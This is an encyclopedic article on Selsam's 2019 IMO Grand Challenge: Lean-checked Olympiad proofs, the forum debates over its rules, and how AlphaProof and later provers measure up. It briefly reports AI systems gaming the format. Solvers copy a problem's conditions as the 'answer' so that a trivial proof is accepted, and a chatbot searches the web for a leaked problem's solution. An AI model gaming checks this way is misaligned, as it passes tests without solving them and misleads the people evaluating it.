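# The IMO Grand Challenge: Daniel Selsam's 2019 proposal for a Lean-based mathematics test for AI, and whether it has been met

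## What was proposed in 2019, and why in Lean

The IMO Grand Challenge is to build an AI system that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly mathematics contest for school students. Daniel Selsam, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, proposed it in September 2019 with a committee of six. The system would receive each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and would have to answer with a proof in Lean. AI systems have since reached gold-medal scores in more than one way, and whether any of them met the challenge depends a good deal on what Selsam and his colleagues meant by it.

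### The contest

The first IMO took place in Romania in 1959. More than 100 countries now send teams of up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About half the contestants win a medal, according to the IMO's official site, with gold, silver and bronze awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The gold threshold, the lowest score that earns gold, varies from year to year because the organizers set it only after the marking.

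The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and none requires calculus. An international jury picks the six from a shortlist of around 30 (Marić and Stojanović-Đurđević, 2020, *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL*). They are usually hard because the solution depends on an idea that is difficult to find. Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* gives the fifth problem of 1987 as an example. The task is to prove that, for any n of at least 3, one can place n points in the plane so that every distance between two of them is irrational and every three of them form a proper triangle with rational area. One solution, which takes only a few lines once someone thinks of using a parabola, puts the points at (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on along y = x². The distance between the i-th and j-th points is then |i −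 j| times the square root of 1 + (i + j)², which is irrational because 1 + (i + j)² falls strictly between two consecutive squares. Every three points form a proper triangle because no straight line meets a parabola three times, and its area is rational because the coordinates are whole numbers.

### Lean

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft in 2013. It is a programming language and also a proof assistant, meaning that people use it to write down mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check. A complete theorem can be very short:

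```lean
theorem square_bound (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line is the statement that, for any real numbers a and b, 2ab is at most a² + b². The proof follows the word `by` and consists of one tactic, a command that carries out one or more proof steps automatically. The tactic `nlinarith` tries to derive an inequality from known facts. The square brackets supply the fact it needs here, that (a − b)² is never negative. That fact, `sq_nonneg`, comes from mathlib, the community-built library of mathematics formalized in Lean.

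A tactic can be as complicated as its programmer likes, because nobody has to trust it. It produces a finished proof in a low-level form, which Polu, Han and Sutskever of OpenAI compare to assembly code, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) concluded that people can trust a proof without understanding why it is correct. They also warned that a single false axiom can make any false theorem provable.

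### The launch

On 7 September 2019, de Moura posted two links without comment on the Lean community's chat forum (de Moura 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge*). Asked whether there was a reward, he replied "glory, awards, AI legend status, 7 digit salaries". One link led to the project's one-page website, also titled *IMO Grand Challenge*. It described the formal-to-formal (F2F) format, in which both the problem and the answer are written in Lean, and listed a few rules labelled as a preliminary proposal.

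De Moura was on the committee, as was Kevin Buzzard, a professor of pure mathematics at Imperial College London who had won IMO gold in 1987. Reid Barton, of the University of Pittsburgh, had won four golds as a student. Percy Liang of Stanford had written papers on machine learning with Selsam. Selsam (2020), in *The IMO Grand Challenge*, lists Sarah Loos under Apple; she had earlier helped build HOList, Google's environment for training neural networks to prove theorems in HOL Light, another proof assistant. Freek Wiedijk of Nijmegen was known for his comparisons of proof assistants. When Massot (2019), in *Team*, asked whether the members would also try to solve the challenge, Selsam answered that for now the committee list only named people who found the challenge productive and would help with the rules and background tools. He offered to add anyone interested.

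The challenge combined two lines of Selsam's earlier work, verified software and machine learning for logic. For the 2017 paper with Liang and David Dill, he wrote Certigrad, a machine-learning system in Lean, along with a machine-checked proof that the gradients it samples are correct on average. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on random logical formulas labelled only by whether each had a solution. The network classified 85% of test problems with 40 variables correctly, and for 70% of the solvable ones the researchers could extract a solution from its internal activations. Conventional solvers were still far better, so in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, Selsam and Bjørner (2019) put a simplified version of the network inside them, where it periodically reset the solver's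 priorities for which variable to try next. The three solvers they modified solved 6%, 10% and 11% more competition problems within the standard time limit than before. The solver still did the exact reasoning, and the network only influenced where it searched. Selsam would propose much the same division of labour for Olympiad problems.

### Why the Olympiad, and why a machine as judge

Selsam told Quanta Magazine that the IMO represents "the hardest class of problems that smart people can be taught to solve" with some reliability. He gave more reasons in his slides of September 2020. The setting is simple, with exact statements, checkable solutions and little background knowledge required, yet experts broadly agreed that the problems were extremely hard for a machine. People all over the world write new ones every year, and a gold medal is a clear mark of success. He also thought that he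 and his colleagues had a real chance of succeeding.

Selsam's model was chess, which had been a guiding goal for researchers for decades before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. In September 2019 he expected no entries before 2021 at the earliest. By May 2021 he had a second model, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose yearly competition steered computer vision research in the 2010s. Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, a thread on the same forum, quotes him as wanting to make the challenge "the ImageNet of the 2020s". The two models do not fit together perfectly, because chess was a distant goal, while ImageNet could measure progress because weak systems could already get some of it right. Selsam saw the difficulty and proposed measuring early progress on easier olympiads, of which there are dozens a year.

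The case for machine-checked proofs was mostly about avoiding disputes over the results. Replying to Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, Selsam wrote that he wanted people to agree on the scoring ahead of time, and feared that human judges would leave room for controversy. But he also wanted to honour the spirit of the real IMO, and would have seen a gold medal won with incomprehensible low-level proofs as more a quirk of the test than progress in AI. There was also a more general reason to want output that a proof assistant could check automatically. Selsam, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Policies for Software-Defined MDPs*, wrote that nobody can take the output of a language model such as GPT-3 on trust, so it is useful only where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

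None of this is unique to Lean. Isabelle, Coq and HOL Light are older proof assistants that could also have done the judging, and in 2017 Selsam and his co-authors had remarked that most of their method would carry over to Coq and, to a lesser extent, Isabelle. Buzzard pointed out that Coq already had an algorithm for geometry problems. HOL Light had HOList. A month before the launch, Eberl had formalized solutions to three of that summer's six problems in Isabelle (*Selected Problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad 2019*, 2019), and Marić and Stojanović-Đurđević's students in Belgrade later built a public collection of Isabelle solutions. Both Isabelle efforts left out geometry because they lacked a suitable library.

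Members of the community around mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, had begun formalizing Olympiad problems before the challenge existed. Many of them were former medallists, by Selsam's account, and he judged that the library already contained most of the necessary background mathematics. Lean 4, the new version de Moura was building with Sebastian Ullrich of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, was also fast enough for programmers to write demanding tactics in Lean itself instead of C++. In his slides, Selsam called Lean 4 the "War Machine" that made the project possible.

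Lean was also the founders' own system. De Moura had created it, Selsam was working on Lean 4, and Microsoft paid them both. The challenge gave Lean a public goal, and Lean's users helped shape the new version. *Tabled Typeclass Resolution* (2020), a paper on Lean 4's internals, credits mathlib's users with exposing cases in which a routine lookup took exponential time or never finished. Jason Rute, a regular on the forum who follows machine learning for proofs, had at first taken the challenge for a "showcase of Microsoft Research", but apologized after Selsam set out his aims. On launch day Rute (2019), in *Intermediate Language*, had suggested writing the problems in a neutral format that users of every proof assistant could read. The founders stayed with Lean, but nobody on the forum seems to have treated the choice as a matter of principle. When Marić (2020), in *Some IMO problem solutions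 formalized in Isabelle/HOL*, told the forum about the Belgrade collection, Johan Commelin, a mathematician and mathlib contributor, replied with a wink that letting other provers make an attempt was part of the challenge, and Selsam thanked Marić for sharing. The reasons for choosing Lean were practical and suited a team that meant to build its own solver on it, but they were weaker reasons for requiring everyone else to use it.

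### The plan of 2020 and 2021

Selsam did not think a machine could learn much from the raw detail of old proofs, because at that level every proof is too specific to its own problem. "There's nothing that works for the next problem," he told Quanta Magazine. He planned for volunteers to formalize past problems and solutions in Lean. The team would then compress the proofs by writing very high-level tactics for the strategies that human contestants learn, such as trying small cases, exploiting symmetry or looking for a quantity that never changes. They would train neural networks to guide the search among these strategies, and finally apply a great deal of computing power.

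The new technical idea was what he called nondeterministic tactics. An ordinary tactic contains instructions like "try f, and if it fails, try g", so its programmer fixes the order of the search in advance. A nondeterministic tactic instead uses a `choose` instruction, which marks a decision and leaves it open. Any search method, with or without a neural network, can then run the same tactic and select which branch to follow.

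Selsam's example was an inequality from the 2002 Junior Balkan Olympiad. For positive a, b and c, one has to prove that

2(a + b + c)² · [1/(a(a + b)) + 1/(b(b + c)) + 1/(c(c + a))] ≥ 27.

The trick is to notice that 2(a + b + c) equals (a + b) + (b + c) + (c + a). The left side is then a product of three sums:

[a + b + c] · [(a + b) + (b + c) + (c + a)] · [1/(a(a + b)) + 1/(b(b + c)) + 1/(c(c + a))].

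Hölder's inequality, a standard tool for contestants, bounds such a product from below. The bound comes from multiplying the first terms of the three sums together and taking the cube root, doing the same with the second and third terms, then adding the three results and cubing the total. Each product is 1, so the bound is (1 + 1 + 1)³ = 27. Selsam's four-line tactic for this chooses a theorem from a dozen standard inequalities, rewrites the left side of the goal until it looks like the left side of the theorem, applies the theorem and tidies up. The programmer doesn't need to know which theorem will work or how to rewrite the goal. Rewriting toward a particular theorem rules out most of the useless rewrites.

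Geometry needed a different method because many proofs begin by adding a point that the problem does not mention. Selsam's approach was to have the program draw an accurate diagram and consider only extra points that have the desired properties in the drawing. He estimated that this cut the number of candidates by several orders of magnitude.

That still left far too many choices, so Selsam, Han and colleagues used a neural network to make them. They built a small experimental language, Dodona, centred on `choose`. At each decision, the network receives the available options and an exact encoding of the rest of the program, which in principle is everything it needs to choose well. One network could therefore learn from many kinds of search problem at once. They trained it on hundreds of artificial tasks, such as arithmetic and list operations, and it did better than uniform guessing on most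 of the held-out tasks. This is thin support for an Olympiad solver, but they presented the experiment mainly as a demonstration of the language, and they called the source of future training data the "elephant in the room".

Much of the plan was not carried out in Lean during these two years. Han (2020) told the forum in *IMO Grand Challenge* that the team's geometry solvers were prototypes in another language, Haskell, and Selsam added that the solvers used many lemmas without proof. The collection of past problems was also small. In *Current status?*, Buzzard told Lacker (2020), who wanted to help, that mathlib contained "very few" as of September 2020. In May 2021 Selsam wrote that the community was still a long way from being able to even state geometry problems.

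### First reactions

Forum members liked the idea from the start. Commelin called it "a really awesome challenge" within hours of the announcement. Another member, Kenny Lau, joked that the AI might find a contradiction in Lean instead.

Buzzard's reaction is the more informative because he had firsthand experience of the contest. He wrote in de Moura's thread that when the question of computers and the IMO had come up at a conference that April, he "just laughed". By September he was less sure. Forum members had formalized some IMO solutions and found a few very straightforward, and Selsam had suggested to him that machine learning might be able to find the short, ingenious proofs of many Olympiad inequalities. He still thought gold was a very lofty ambition, but he would not have been surprised if some Lean tactic solved the occasional question.

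Expectations for the near term were very low, even among the founders. De Moura told Quanta Magazine that if Lean had entered the 2020 contest, "we'd probably get a zero." The following May, Scott Morrison, a mathematician active on the forum, suggested starting with a lower target and said he would be extremely impressed by any system that could convincingly score 1 point out of 42. Two months later, Myers (2021) reported in *IMO 2021* that someone on an Olympiad website believed AI was ready to attempt full IMO problems. Selsam replied, "Not this year :)". He and his colleagues had been busy with Lean 4 and with moving mathlib to it.

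## How the test would be run and marked

The rules filled a few short paragraphs on the project's website, and Selsam told the forum that they were very much up for debate. The main rule was the formal-to-formal format, which Marić and Stojanović-Đurđević restated from the site in 2020.

At first the site gave the purpose of this format as "to eliminate the need for human judges". In Commelin's thread on launch day, Massot warned that the IMO's judges would not like the phrase, because some mathematicians feel threatened by formal proof. Selsam replied that this had never occurred to him. The site's later wording, "to remove ambiguity about the scoring rules", is closer to the reason he gave on the forum. Rute had misread the page as describing a contest in which people would write the proofs in Lean. He suggested thinking of it as a computer IMO, like computer chess.

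### Ten minutes for the kernel

Lean's kernel must be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, which the founders thought was about as long as a human judge spends on a student's solution. Selsam also expected the limit to discourage incomprehensible low-level proofs, since it caps how much calculation a proof can contain. For example, a solver that used Sturm sequences, a method for counting the real roots of a polynomial, would have to include in its proof verified versions of every fact it used about them, and the kernel would have to check all of it within the 10 minutes. If proofs were still too low-level, Selsam could shorten the limit.

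The strictness of the 10-minute limit depends on what a proof may assume. Scott Morrison asked whether the limit included compiling the parts of mathlib that a proof used. Selsam said that the kernel would check a background library once, beforehand, but he wanted that library to contain only theorems that contestants may cite without proof and facts too obvious for them to mention. Morrison thought this restriction would take a lot of work for little gain, since most of mathlib is irrelevant to Olympiad problems. Another forum member, Mario Carneiro, proposed allowing everything and keeping the right to reject a solution that used some "cheating theorem". He added that picking the relevant results out of a large library is itself a useful skill. Nine days after his first answer, Selsam dropped the idea of a blacklist and said that any proof Lean could check in a reasonable time should count.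 Floris van Doorn, a mathlib contributor, agreed, saying he could not think of a mathlib result that would help at the IMO but that students would not be allowed to use.

A kernel check also needs precautions that the founders did not write down. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems for the 2024 IMO, sets them out in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. A solution should depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This excludes the tactic `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and relies on an extra axiom for Lean to accept the result. Nothing in the solver's file may change what the problem statement means.

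### How many problems make a gold medal

The AI gets no partial credit, which fits a judge that can only accept or reject a proof. Each problem is worth 7 points or none, so the total is always a multiple of 7, from 0 to 42. The number of problems a system must solve for gold is the gold threshold divided by seven, rounded up. A threshold from 29 to 35 therefore requires five full solutions, and one from 22 to 28 requires four.

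The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* page lists the gold-medal thresholds from 2019 to 2025 as 31, 31, 24, 34, 32, 29 and 35, and the threshold for 2026 was 29. Four solutions would have been enough for gold only once in those years, in 2021, and in seven of the 21 contests from 2006 to 2026. In 1987, when Buzzard won his medal, gold required a perfect score of 42.

Human contestants also earn points for incomplete work, and these can decide a medal. At the 2026 contest, official graders marked proofs by the AI system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30, a gold-level score. Without partial credit it would have scored 28, one point short of gold.

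Nobody knows in advance what score will earn a gold medal. Since 2015 the IMO jury has voted on how many medals of each kind to award without seeing which scores those numbers correspond to, as Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*. Moving a boundary by one point always affects some students. It usually makes no difference to a machine that scores either 0 or 7 on each problem, but if the boundary moves from 28 to 29, the machine has to solve five problems instead of four.

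### Time, computing power and openness

The AI has the same four and a half hours as the students for each set of three problems, and it may use any amount of computing power. The time limit is therefore a loose restriction, since a rich team can run thousands of searches in parallel. In his 2021 thread, Rute imagined one team with a two-billion-dollar neural network and another that ran a solver for a month, and thought the community would have to discuss whether either had earned a gold medal. Under the 2019 rules, the month-long run would exceed the time limit, but the expensive network would be allowed if its owners published it.

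The rules on the site de Moura had linked to require the AI to be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the contest, and they forbid it to query the internet. Early release lets others check that nobody adjusted the system after seeing the problems. The internet ban keeps the AI from looking up solutions. In the forum thread *IMO 2025 problem statements*, which Myers (2025) started, Ralph Furman described rushing to test chatbots on the new problems as soon as they leaked. He had seen one of them, Grok 4, search the web for the problem and its solution.

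Selsam expected to have to relax the openness rule. In May 2021 he called it ideal for ensuring that the winning technology advanced science, but thought it might not be feasible if the network was an organization's only billion-dollar model. "We'll have to adjust the rules depending on the technical approaches taken," he wrote. For systems that nobody could package and run in a neutral environment, he thought teams might have to report their own results on an honour code. A closed system breaks the rules as written, but Selsam would not necessarily have rejected it for that reason.

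### Problems that ask for an answer

The format's worst flaw concerns "determine" problems, which ask the contestant to find an answer and prove it correct. All five non-geometry problems in 2025 were of this kind, and *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 among the 149 shortlist problems in FIMO, a collection of formalized problems.

Problem 4 of 2019 asks for all pairs of positive integers k and n such that

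k! = (2ⁿ − 1)(2ⁿ − 2)(2ⁿ − 4)···(2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻¹).

The answers are (1, 1) and (3, 2), since 1! = 1 and 3! = 3 · 2. The harder part is showing that there are no others, and one way is to count factors of 2. The right side has exactly 0 + 1 + ... + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 of them. The left side, k!, always has fewer than k, so k must be greater than n(n − 1)/2. But the right side is a product of n numbers smaller than 2ⁿ, so it is less than 2^(n²), and from n = 5 onwards the factorial of any k greater than n(n − 1)/2 is larger than that. This leaves n = 3 and n = 4, where the right side is 168 and 20,160, neither of which is a factorial.

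A natural way to pose the problem in Lean is to leave two blanks, each marked with Lean's placeholder `sorry`:

```lean
def answer : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry

theorem result :
    {(k, n) : ℕ × ℕ | 0 < k ∧ 0 < n ∧
      k.factorial = ∏ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 ^ n - 2 ^ i)} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The solver fills the first blank with a set of pairs, and the second with a proof that this set is exactly the set of solutions. A student's answer would be {(1, 1), (3, 2)}. But a solver can instead copy the condition from the theorem and answer "the set of all positive k and n that satisfy the equation". The theorem then has the same set on both sides of the equals sign, and the one-word proof `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself, completes it. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since the theorem is true, but the solver has only restated the question.

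In the design note *Determine* (dselsam, 2020), Selsam demonstrated the same trick on Problem 1 of the 2019 contest and tried to block it by restricting the form of the answer. One idea was to accept only sets for which a program can decide whether any given candidate belongs. This rule is too strict for Problem 1, which asks for functions on the integers, because no program can decide in general whether two such functions are equal. It is also too lax for Problem 4. As van Doorn pointed out in Rute's 2019 thread *How to help?*, a program can test any pair (k, n) by computing both sides of the equation, so the copied condition passes.

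Requiring a finite list does not help either. Van Doorn gave the example of a solver that proves only that k and n must both be less than 10^(10^100). It can define its answer as the list of all pairs below that bound that satisfy the equation. The list is finite and the proof is short, since every solution lies below the bound and everything on the list is a solution by definition. Lean never has to compute the list, which no computer could do. A human marker would reject the answer, because a contestant may not leave out an infeasible amount of work. Yet the proof by factors of 2 also starts with a bound, n < 5, and then checks the remaining cases. The two proofs differ only in how much checking remains, which a restriction on the answer's type does not take into account.

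Van Doorn first suggested easy mode, in which the formal statement already contains the answer. He thought everyone would agree that finding the answer was not the hard part. Massot disagreed, saying that even the easy Problem 1 of 2019 becomes much easier once the solutions are known. Van Doorn accepted this, and Selsam insisted that the challenge include finding the answer as well as proving it.

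For more recent AI systems, van Doorn's instinct was partly right. Liu and colleagues had a language model look for answers in ordinary language, then inserted them into the Lean statements for a separate prover. On PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from a university contest, the model found 86% of the 340 hidden answers. The prover proved 36 of the 660 statements, compared with 43 when it was given the correct answers, so most of the difficulty was in the proofs. But the prover did much worse when it had to fill in both blanks by itself. On miniF2F, a widely used set of formalized competition problems, it solved 57 of 244, compared with 215 in easy mode. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a lack of training on problems with blanks.

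Writing the answer into a statement also makes it easy to change the question by accident. Buzzard gave an example in *Meta IMO result*, a thread begun by Sid (2022). The original problem was to find the smallest N with a certain property involving seventh powers, but the formal version required only a proof that N is at least 19. Meta's program ruled out 1 to 18 by brute force and never had to show that 19 works.

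Van Doorn also raised the possibility of a whitelist, which would let answers use only approved expressions. Buzzard said that the answer to such a problem should really be a sequence of buttons to press on a calculator. Chris Hughes then wrote a Lean definition of "calculatorable" numbers, built from 0, 1 and π with arithmetic, square roots, sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms. This covers many problems that ask for a number, but not Problem 1 of 2019, whose answers are the zero function and f(x) = 2x + c for any integer c. Selsam feared that a complete whitelist would be complicated and still too forgiving, too restrictive or both.

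The question came up again in *meaning of "determine number"*, a thread by Skrivan (2022). One member half-seriously proposed accepting only the plain numeral, so that if the answer was 9, both 9 + 0 and 3² would be rejected. The discussion had started with Problem 3 of 2006, whose answer is 9√2/32. Myers looked up the official marking scheme for that problem and found nothing about which forms of the number are acceptable, so human markers evidently manage without a definition.

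Selsam relied on the same kind of judgment. People would inspect each answer and decide whether it was reasonable, while the kernel alone would check the proof. He doubted that anyone could define an acceptable answer for all future problems, but expected broad agreement about any particular one. This brings back a human judge, but usually only for a line or two, and it seems the best available remedy. It guards against a trick that Liu and colleagues often caught systems using, which was to copy the problem's conditions instead of solving it. They had to remove the spurious proofs by hand. In 2024 Google DeepMind also took the stricter course and had its AlphaProof system find the answers itself.

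### Translating the problems

Someone still has to write the Lean statements, and a small slip can make a problem trivial or false. Selsam considered most past problems in algebra and number theory easy to state, but Lean's arithmetic can cause errors even there. Its natural numbers include no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0. Division by zero also gives 0, and 7 divided by 2 gives 3 if both are whole numbers. The subtractions in Problem 4 are safe because 2ⁿ is always the larger number, but an AI attempt at Problem 6 of 2001 used a miniF2F statement that natural-number subtraction had made wrong. Myers recommends the ordinary number types with explicit conditions such as 0 < n, and extra hypotheses wherever an expression could otherwise take a meaningless value.

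Students also assume that a triangle has three distinct corners, or that a set is not empty. A widely copied version of Problem 5 of 1971 asks for a proof that a finite set with a certain property exists, and the empty set trivially has that property. Myers found a scan of the original paper, which says "non-empty", and posted it in his thread *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025).

Combinatorics problems can require many definitions before they can be stated formally. Marić and Stojanović-Đurđević formalized a 2017 shortlist problem about dividing a rectangle into smaller ones. Its solution is short and elegant, but they first had to define a rectangle, the unit squares inside it, and what it means for rectangles to overlap or to cover another rectangle. Myers warns that in problems about games, a formal strategy must depend only on information the player already has.

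Geometry was the largest gap in mathlib. In September 2020 the team told Quanta Magazine that it hoped to fill the library's gaps before the next contest, so that Lean could express every question. After the 2025 contest, Myers listed the 32 geometry problems set since 2006 and judged that mathlib had the definitions to state 14 of them cleanly. The others needed definitions of such things as arcs, angle bisectors or convex polygons. He had earlier proposed that no entrant should score on a problem that the existing library cannot state reasonably. Under that rule, with the 2025 library, even a perfect solver could have earned only 28 points on the 2018 paper, below the gold threshold of 31, because both of its geometry problems need missing definitions.

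### Keeping entrants honest

The 2019 rules did not stop a team from writing its own Lean statements, or from entering quietly and announcing only a good result. Myers, who was not on the committee, worked out in more detail than its members what a fair contest would need. In November 2022 he proposed that all entrants using the same proof assistant agree on the formal statements, which should follow published conventions and be independently reviewed. If a statement later turned out to be wrong, or to reveal too much, everyone who had used it would score zero on that problem. Entrants would have to declare publicly before the contest that they were taking part, and promise to publish their results even if every score was zero.

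Two months later, in Lacker's thread, he added that coding and training must finish before the contest, so that no system could learn from published solutions. He also wanted marks that outsiders could verify without the IMO's unpublished marking schemes. As far as he knew, no public claim of AI success on Olympiad-like problems had used new problems, an advance declaration or independently agreed statements.

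In January 2025 Myers published IMOLean, the collection that includes his conventions, as a personal project. It leaves the answers blank for the solver to fill in and for people to review. The test also requires a choice of Lean and mathlib version. An AI trained on an old version may have trouble with lemmas that have since been renamed, but a recent version lets every entrant benefit from improvements that others have shared. Myers suggested that the organizers could announce the exact version shortly before the contest. In July he posted his statements of the 2025 problems and wrote that if several teams reported results in Lean without using a common version, they would have "earned criticism for evading comparability".

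### What was left undone

In May 2020 Rute asked, in *Is this happening in 2020?*, whether there would be formal rules, which version of Lean they would specify, and whether an AI would have to supply answers as well as proofs. None of the replies settled these points. A year later Selsam posted a list of unresolved complications. Besides the difficulty of the IMO and the problems with closed systems, he worried that teams would tune their programs to known problems. He proposed a running leaderboard that would use new Olympiad problems as they came out. He also wanted the volunteers who wrote proofs and tactics to share the credit if the winning system depended on their work. By then Rute had decided that the heart of the challenge was just whether a computer could win IMO gold, and what it would take. Selsam agreed, but asked everyone not to "over-claim until you do well on a fresh IMO".

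The rules never got past the preliminary stage. In January 2023 Rute called the challenge more of an idea than a concrete plan, and Buzzard, who was on the committee, wrote that "as far as I know it's not active". In July 2025 a newcomer to the forum asked whether a winning AI had to find both the answer and the proof on its own. Rute replied, "There aren't exactly rules here," but he thought people would be quick to criticize a system that did not do both.

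## Judging the systems that wrote Lean proofs

AlphaProof was the first Lean prover to come close enough to a gold medal for the details of the 2019 rules to matter. In July 2024, it and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points on that year's IMO problems, one short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported the score and outlined the method. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method in more detail.

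### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is Lean's current list of hypotheses and unproved goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. The player loses one point per tactic, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proof, only the part with the longest proof counts, which rewards splits into parts of similar difficulty.

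A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input and outputs possible tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. DeepMind trained it first on about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from mathlib, each pairing a position with the tactic that the human author used there.

The network guides a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go. At a position s, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

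Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q is γ^(n−1), where n is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a discount factor, so a tactic that seems to leave one step has a Q of 1 and longer routes have a lower Q. π is the network's initial preference for the tactic, and τ adjusts how strongly that preference counts. N is the number of times the search has tried a tactic, and c(s) sets the weight of exploration. The second term shrinks each time the search returns to the same tactic, so the search eventually tries the others. When several goals all need proof, the search starts with the one that looks hardest.

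All this needs far more practice problems than people have written in Lean. Experts formalized about 2,500, and DeepMind used these to train a version of its language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. To improve the translator, the team ran it on problems that already had a correct Lean version and kept the attempts that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to that version. The translator eventually turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Its first attempt was right 60% of the time on 50 representative IMO problems, and only a third of the time for combinatorics. But a mistranslated problem can still serve as practice, because it is a precise statement that is either provable or not.

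In the main training phase, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, searching more on those it had failed on before. The network learned from every proof or disproof that Lean accepted, and the team discarded the failed attempts. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The translation had used another 100,000 TPU-days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training on each problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and a copy of the network goes through the same training on these and the original. Hubert and colleagues report that on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes on one chip per problem, 44% with 12 hours, and 58% when the extra training used an average of 500 chip-days per problem.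 Even then, it solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory.

### The 2024 result under the 2019 rules

The contest results roughly matched those percentages. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem in Lean, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it. That problem was written in AlphaGeometry 2's own specialized language rather than Lean because mathlib lacked the necessary definitions.

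All-or-nothing marking leaves the score at 28, since every solution was complete, but gaining the one point needed for gold would require solving another whole problem. The Lean proofs alone were worth 21 points, a bronze-medal score. Myers, who marked the solutions with the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, later wrote that geometry proofs of this kind are strictly speaking informal, because they depend on checking a diagram for the positions of the points.

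The time limit is a bigger obstacle. Each of the three Lean proofs took two to three days, far longer than a whole session of the contest. Under a literal reading of the rules, this entry would score no points, because the only solution found in time was not in Lean. That score would greatly understate what AlphaProof could do. Earlier systems could typically solve only a few of the easiest past IMO problems, and just five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6. Still, the time limit is the only limit the rules place on the effort spent finding a proof.

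The human translation, however, breaks no rule of a formal-to-formal test. Its effect was also limited, since DeepMind's automatic translator, tried on the side, correctly formalized Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved. Even the experts could not formalize Problem 5 on the first day. A fairer complaint is that DeepMind arranged the translation itself, whereas Myers had proposed in 2022 that entrants agree on shared statements.

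AlphaProof did not fully meet Myers's condition that training finish before the contest. DeepMind stopped the main training and froze the settings before the problems came out, but AlphaProof trained further on variants of the problems afterwards. This seems harmless, since the variants came from the problem statement and not from anyone's solution.

AlphaProof fails the requirement that the system be public before the contest and easy to reproduce. DeepMind later released pseudocode and its collection of past problems, but Hubert and colleagues concede that most academic groups probably could not carry out the training.

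### Who found the answer to Problem 6

Problem 6 concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to find the smallest c such that, for every function of this kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. The function f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number, gives two values, which are 0 if r is whole and 2 if it is not. The harder part is to show that no such function gives more than two values.

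The experts had left the answer blank, although the Lean statement that DeepMind published contains the 2 and so looks like easy mode. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code to experiment, proposed 500 candidates for each problem that needed an answer. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. This eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

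So a language model guessed the answer and AlphaProof proved it. This satisfies Selsam's demand that the AI find the answer as well as the proof, if the two programs count as a single entrant. Allowing 500 guesses was less generous than it may seem, because a correct guess earned no points without a proof. Gemini also guessed the answer to Problem 5 correctly, but AlphaProof found no proof and got no points.

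### Seed-Prover and Aristotle in 2025

A gold medal in 2025 required five complete solutions. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that five of that year's problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any AI had solved. A Lean prover therefore had to solve all of the other five to have a realistic chance of gold.

Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 30 points within three days, enough for silver. It had four complete solutions and part of a fifth, so all-or-nothing marking would have given it 28. It later completed the fifth, which gave it enough problems for gold, but well after any deadline the 2019 rules would have allowed. ByteDance, like DeepMind, used a separate program for geometry.

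Aristotle, built by the startup Harmonic, produced solutions to the same number of problems. Its language model drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas and translates each lemma into Lean. A search then looks for Lean proofs of the lemmas, and the language model revises the plan when the search fails to prove some of them. Aristotle also has a dedicated geometry solver.

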